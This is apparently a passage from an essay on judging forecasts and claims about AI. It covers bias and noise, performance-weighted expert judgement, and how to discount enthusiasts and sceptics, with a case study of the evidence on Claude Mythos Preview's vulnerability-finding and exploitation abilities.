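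Suppose forecasters estimate the chance that two flips of a fair coin will both land heads. A forecaster who learns the result of the first flip should answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails. These answers vary with the truth, so their variation reflects information. A forecaster who wrongly thinks the coin lands heads 60% of the time will answer 60% or 0%. These answers average 30%, and the excess over the correct 25% is bias. A third forecaster hears the result of an unrelated flip and mistakes it for the first one. The answers average 25%, but their variation is noise because it has no connection with the outcome.

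A reader can correct for a consistent bias but not for random error. In the next example, two commentators estimate how much time each of five AI tools saves.

| | Tool A | Tool B | Tool C | Tool D | Tool E | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True saving | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | |
| Enthusiast's estimate | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 20 points |
| Erratic commentator's estimate | 30% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 40% | 12 points |

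The erratic commentator has no overall lean and a smaller average error. But a reader who knows the enthusiast's lean can subtract 20 points from each estimate and get every answer right. No such correction works for the erratic commentator. Real enthusiasts are never this regular, but many may be better sources than their average error suggests.

Satopää and colleagues analysed tournaments, sponsored by the US intelligence community, in which people forecast mostly political events. They estimated that eliminating noise would cut ordinary forecasters' error by about 50%, eliminating bias would cut it by about 25%, and supplying the missing information would remove the rest. Most groups tended to expect too much change. The figures for AI commentators could be quite different, since enthusiasm did not determine who joined these tournaments. Even so, the results are a reason not to treat bias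 as the only source of error in a forecast.

Roger Cooke's method weights experts by how well they answer test questions, whose answers the analyst knows or will soon learn. Experts answer these along with the other questions, giving a middle estimate for each quantity and a range that they are 90% sure contains the true value. They score well for statistical accuracy if about nine in ten of their ranges contain the true value, and for informativeness if their ranges are narrow. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to experts whose statistical accuracy falls below a threshold.

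Suppose two AI commentators each give 90% ranges for ten benchmark results. Two results fall outside the first commentator's ranges and seven fall outside the second's. If the ranges were 90% reliable, two or more misses would happen about 26% of the time, and seven or more about nine times in a million. The second commentator would get almost no weight, whether the forecasts were too optimistic or too pessimistic.

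Weighting experts by their performance on test questions usually beats a plain average. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 studies on subjects from food safety to volcanoes. They set the weights using 80% of each study's test questions and checked them on the other 20%. The weighted combination scored better than equal weights in 26 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended this to 49 studies, and performance weighting scored better in 42. It was slightly less statistically accurate than equal weighting, but scored better overall because its ranges were narrower.

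Cooke and colleagues also tested whether some experts are really better than others or just luckier. They randomly shuffled the answers among the experts in each study, which should make little difference if only luck separates them. The experts' performance varied far more before the shuffling than after it. Past accuracy on test questions is therefore a sound reason to give one expert more weight than another.

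But most of the improvement in the experts' middle estimates came from asking for ranges rather than from weighting. Cooke and colleagues found that the usual method, averaging everyone's best guess, had a typical error 1.46 times that of combining the experts' full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times that of combining them with performance weights. Performance weighting therefore improved on equal weighting by only about 13%. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The average of their best guesses was 533, but both ways of combining their ranges gave figures close to the true number, 200.

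Earlier tests of performance weights had mixed results. According to Colson and Cooke, Robert Clemen found that the weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be chance, and a later analysis of 40 studies found no significant difference. Those researchers removed one test question at a time, set the weights with the rest, and scored the combination on the missing question. Colson and Cooke object that this penalises performance weights unfairly, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight just before the combination is scored on that question. The objection is reasonable, but Cooke developed the method and co-wrote both favourable reviews, so the usual caution about interested speakers applies.

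Reliable weights also require enough test questions. Colson and Cooke report that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy score by a factor of three or more. In one of the 33 studies, performance weights did worse than equal weights however many questions the analysts used to set them. Weighting skilled forecasters may not be worth the effort. Satopää and colleagues found that weights based on past accuracy could reduce bias and add information among untrained forecasters, but a plain average did about as well among superforecasters, except shortly before the outcome. A reader with three or four scored forecasts from each AI commentator should probably use a plain average, after correcting for any bias the commentators share.

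### When there is no record

Most statements about AI come from people whose past judgements nobody has scored. A reader can still separate the part of a statement that others can check from the part that depends on the speaker's judgement. How much to believe the first part depends on the results of checking it, so the speaker's reliability matters only for the second.

Anthropic's claims about the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview show why this helps. In April 2026, Anthropic said the model was a leap forward both in finding weaknesses in software and in working out how to exploit them. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could secure their software, and offered up to $100 million in free use.

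Many people treated this as a single claim to accept or reject. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes someone who did not doubt some of the results but said the announcement "smells overhyped", partly because outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. Rob Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, responds to people who thought his video about the model was too alarmist, and gives them a 50/50 chance of being right. A single probability for the whole claim doesn't show whether the evidence is equally weak throughout or strong for one part and weak for another.

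Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) separates the two abilities and measures exploitation with an index that combines about 15 benchmarks. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. One of the four benchmarks behind much of the jump was Anthropic's own, but outsiders had also tested the model, including the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes the model as a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. A reader can therefore accept this part of the claim without trusting Anthropic's enthusiasm.

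Some sceptics concluded that Mythos Preview was no better than GPT-5.5. Epoch AI explains that several of the comparisons used an early version of the model, which was very close to GPT-5.5, or benchmarks on which both models scored near the maximum. The sceptics' figures could therefore be accurate without supporting a conclusion about the version that organisations received.

The evidence about finding weaknesses is less clear. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious weaknesses reported was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it (about 3.6 times as many) in May. But Epoch AI points out that spending on the search had also risen sharply, so earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with the same budget. The missing denominator is the cost of the search. If the organisations had spent four times as much in May as in a typical month of 2025, they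 would have reported slightly fewer weaknesses per dollar.

For this part, readers have to rely more on users' reports. Mozilla, Palo Alto Networks, Cloudflare and Amazon Web Services all gave positive reports, but Anthropic had given its partners free credits, and Epoch AI warns against treating the partners as neutral. The four may also have been impressed for similar reasons. If the correlation between their errors were 0.5, their reports would count as 1.6 independent ones.

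Statements that go against a speaker's general view are more useful. Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers, but said that it had not found any entirely new kind of weakness. The model found one minor weakness in curl, a heavily audited code library, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was better than earlier tools. Yet curl's maintainers agreed with Cloudflare that it raised few false alarms.

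Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was clearly much better than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses. It was also very capable at finding them, but so were earlier models, and its main advantages there seemed to be fewer false alarms and better judgement of which weaknesses were serious. The announcement's claims about exploitation therefore deserved more confidence than its claims about discovery, and it would have been a mistake either to discount all of them because of their source or to accept them all.

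Anthropic's view that the model was too dangerous for general release was a judgement that benchmarks alone couldn't settle. If Anthropic would say this about 90% of models that were too dangerous and 60% of those that weren't, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5, enough to raise a reader's belief from 50% to 60%. The figure for models that weren't too dangerous is a guess about Anthropic's motives. A warning can advertise a model, which would make the figure higher, but restricting a model loses sales, which would make it lower. A reader who can't tell which effect is stronger should try several figures and see whether the conclusion changes.

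### Objections to discounting

A speaker's motives don't refute an argument, so a discount for motive should apply only to what the reader has to take on trust. If the reader can check every step, as in a mathematical proof, an enthusiast's motives are irrelevant. But readers often have to trust that the speaker has left out nothing important. For example, an investor in an AI company may argue from three accurate case studies that its product saves time. The investor's motive doesn't make the case studies false, but it is a good reason to ask how many other customers tried the product. If there were no others, the discount should disappear.

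Discounting enthusiasts also seems perverse, because people who like AI tools use them more and may know about abilities that an occasional user would miss. In the terms of Satopää and colleagues' model, they may have both more information and more bias, and a good adjustment removes only the bias. But experience doesn't guarantee accuracy. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in the 33 studies were statistically accurate, although the questions were from their own fields. METR's programmers had years of experience with their projects and still misjudged whether AI was saving them time.

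Experience therefore deserves weight where it shows up in results. Without results, a reader can at least ask experienced users about things that experience makes easy to observe. Someone who has used a coding tool every day for a year is a good source on which tasks it fails at, but may be no better than others at estimating how much time it saves.

Sceptics are selected too, so the same formulas apply to them. People who doubt AI may avoid using it, publicise its failures and find an audience that enjoys hearing about them. Each criticism from the sceptic in the first table has a ratio of 0.92. If 20 such sceptics criticised a system independently, belief would fall from 50% to 15%. With a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, it would fall only to 46%, a change the same size as the rise to 54% when 20 enthusiasts praise a system.

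The most serious objection to discounting every favourable report is that evidence can never correct the discount. If a reader dismisses each success because an enthusiast reported it, a hundred real successes will not change the reader's opinion. This would be especially harmful in AI, where many forecasters have underestimated progress. Starting with low expectations and discounting all good news both lead a reader to underestimate progress.

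Readers can correct for bias by subtracting a fixed amount from a report instead of dismissing it. In Kahn's model, the reader first estimates an expert's usual bias, then subtracts it from what the expert says. Suppose an enthusiast's stated odds are typically three times too high, and a reader with no other evidence thinks a claim is 50% likely.

| Enthusiast's stated probability | Stated odds | Odds after dividing by three | Reader's new belief |
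|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 25% |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| 97% | 32 to 1 | 11 to 1 | 92% |

This reader's belief stays the same after ordinary enthusiasm, rises after unusually strong enthusiasm and falls after lukewarm support. The correction assumes that the enthusiast's probabilities, apart from the lean, are neither too extreme nor too cautious. If the enthusiast gives every claim a 97% probability, the lean is larger than a factor of three, and the reader needs to estimate it again.

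The reader should also revise the discount as results come in. Suppose the enthusiast with the record of 100 verdicts judges another 50 strong systems and 50 weak ones the next year, and praises 48 of the strong ones but only 25 of the weak ones. With both years combined and one added to each count, the ratio for praise rises from 1.09 to 1.38, so praise now raises belief from 50% to 58%. If the enthusiast has really become more discriminating, the newer verdicts deserve more weight than the older ones, and the ratio should rise further.

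The reader can apply the same rules to enthusiasts and sceptics. Before learning which side a statement supports, the reader decides what would count as an adequate test, what ratio to give a speaker without a track record, and how much correlation to assume among people who agree. The reader then changes those choices only in response to scored results.

To check for unequal treatment, the reader can consider whether they would judge the same kind of evidence differently if it came from the other side. Someone who rejects a company's ten successful demonstrations because the number of attempts is missing should also reject a critic's ten screenshots of failures as evidence of how often the system fails. Someone who accepts a critic's single verified failure as proof that a system can fail should accept a company's single verified success as proof that it can succeed. Applying the same rule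 to both sides will still give one side more weight if its statements keep passing the tests and the other's don't.
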